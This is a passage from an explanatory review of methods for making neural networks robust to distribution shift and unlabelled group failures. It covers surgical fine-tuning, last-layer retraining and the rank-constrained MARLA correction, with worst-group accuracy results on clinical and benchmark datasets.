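*Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared the effects of fine-tuning different blocks of layers, one at a time, on a small amount of data from the new distribution. Tuning the first layers worked best for corrupted images, the middle layers for new subpopulations of the same classes, and the last layers for changes in how features relate to labels, including spurious correlations. Tuning only the best block often matched or beat training the whole network. This is consistent with the ImageNet-C results, where training a new last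 layer helped much less than training all the layers.

In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) give stronger evidence that networks already learn good enough features for a new domain. They trained networks in the standard way on several domains, such as photographs and sketches, froze the features and fitted a new last layer using labelled data that included the test domain. Accuracy on the test domain was much higher than with methods designed to generalise to unseen domains. However, the experiment doesn't show how to find the right last layer without labels from the new domain.

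The claim also depends on how the network learned its features. On Waterbirds with watermarks, Alavi retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained network on randomised images and reached a worst-group accuracy of 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining all the layers. On the cats and dogs with four shortcuts, the network had started from random weights, and retraining the last layer reached only 19.0%, compared with about 71% for all the layers. This network had hardly learned to recognise the animals, so it had few useful features for a new last layer to use.

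### Clinical data and groups that nobody has labelled

Developers may not know which groups a model will fail on in deployment. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proposes MARLA, a correction for this situation, and tests it on medical data as well as the usual benchmarks.

Like automatic feature reweighting (AFR), MARLA starts from a network trained in the standard way and gives more weight to the held-out examples that this network gets wrong. AFR then refits the entire last layer, whereas MARLA first finds the k directions in which the weighted features vary most. It then adds a correction to the original scores f(x) that can use only those directions:

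f(x) + AᵀVₖᵀh(x)

Here h(x) contains the network's features, the columns of Vₖ are the k directions, and A is the only part that MARLA trains. This restriction should make it harder for the correction to fit noise in a few heavily weighted examples. In an ablation, MARLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.1% on Waterbirds and 75.3% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. A version that could change the whole last layer reached 82.0% and 56.4%.

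The table gives the methods' worst-group accuracy when no group labels were available, even for choosing settings. GRACE is an international registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, and MIMIC-IV contains intensive-care records.

| Data | Standard training | AFR | DFR | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 93.3 ± 0.7% | 52.7 ± 14.4% | – | 94.2 ± 1.6% |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1 ± 0.0% | 74.2 ± 1.2% | – | 78.2 ± 2.0% |
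| CheXpert | 41.7 ± 3.4% | – | 75.8 ± 0.3% | 75.3 ± 0.4% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 ± 4.7% | – | 89.0 ± 0.2% | 90.1 ± 0.1% |
| CelebA | 57.6 ± 0.8% | – | 73.7 ± 0.8% | 82.8 ± 0.5% |

MARLA clearly improved on standard training on MIMIC-IV, but its gain on GRACE was smaller than the variation between runs. More importantly, a correction can do great harm when the original network has little wrong with it. AFR lost 41 points on GRACE, perhaps because few of the network's errors reflected a neglected group. On CheXpert, MARLA gained 34 points, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%. Yang and colleagues class that dataset as imbalanced in both attributes and labels, so a shift in the decision threshold may explain part of the change.

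Gourabathina and colleagues also tested methods that knew only some of the relevant groups. On CivilComments, they revealed one identity at a time and measured accuracy across all the identities. DFR reached between 64.0% and 66.5%, depending on the identity, and MARLA between 65.2% and 66.8%. Standard training reached 48.0%, so correcting for one identity seems to have helped with others, unlike in UrbanCars. However, DFR scored 64.4% in the comparison without any group labels, so knowing one identity may have added little. (The two comparisons may not define groups in the same way, because standard training scored 63.2% in the other one.)

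Partial labels can also mislead developers when they choose a model's settings. Mixup trains on blends of examples and doesn't use group labels. On GRACE, it had a worst-group accuracy of 92.3% when the researchers chose its settings by worst-class accuracy. When they chose the settings by accuracy across age groups, worst-group accuracy fell to 52.3% for groups defined by age and sex together. A drop this large may partly reflect unstable training.

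These tests use real patients, but they compare groups defined by age, sex or race, not patients from a later year or a different hospital. MARLA also requires held-out data that contains the kinds of failure that will matter later. Gourabathina and colleagues mention that new variants and vaccination changed the relevant patient groups during the COVID-19 pandemic. A correction fitted early in the pandemic would have had no examples of those later groups.
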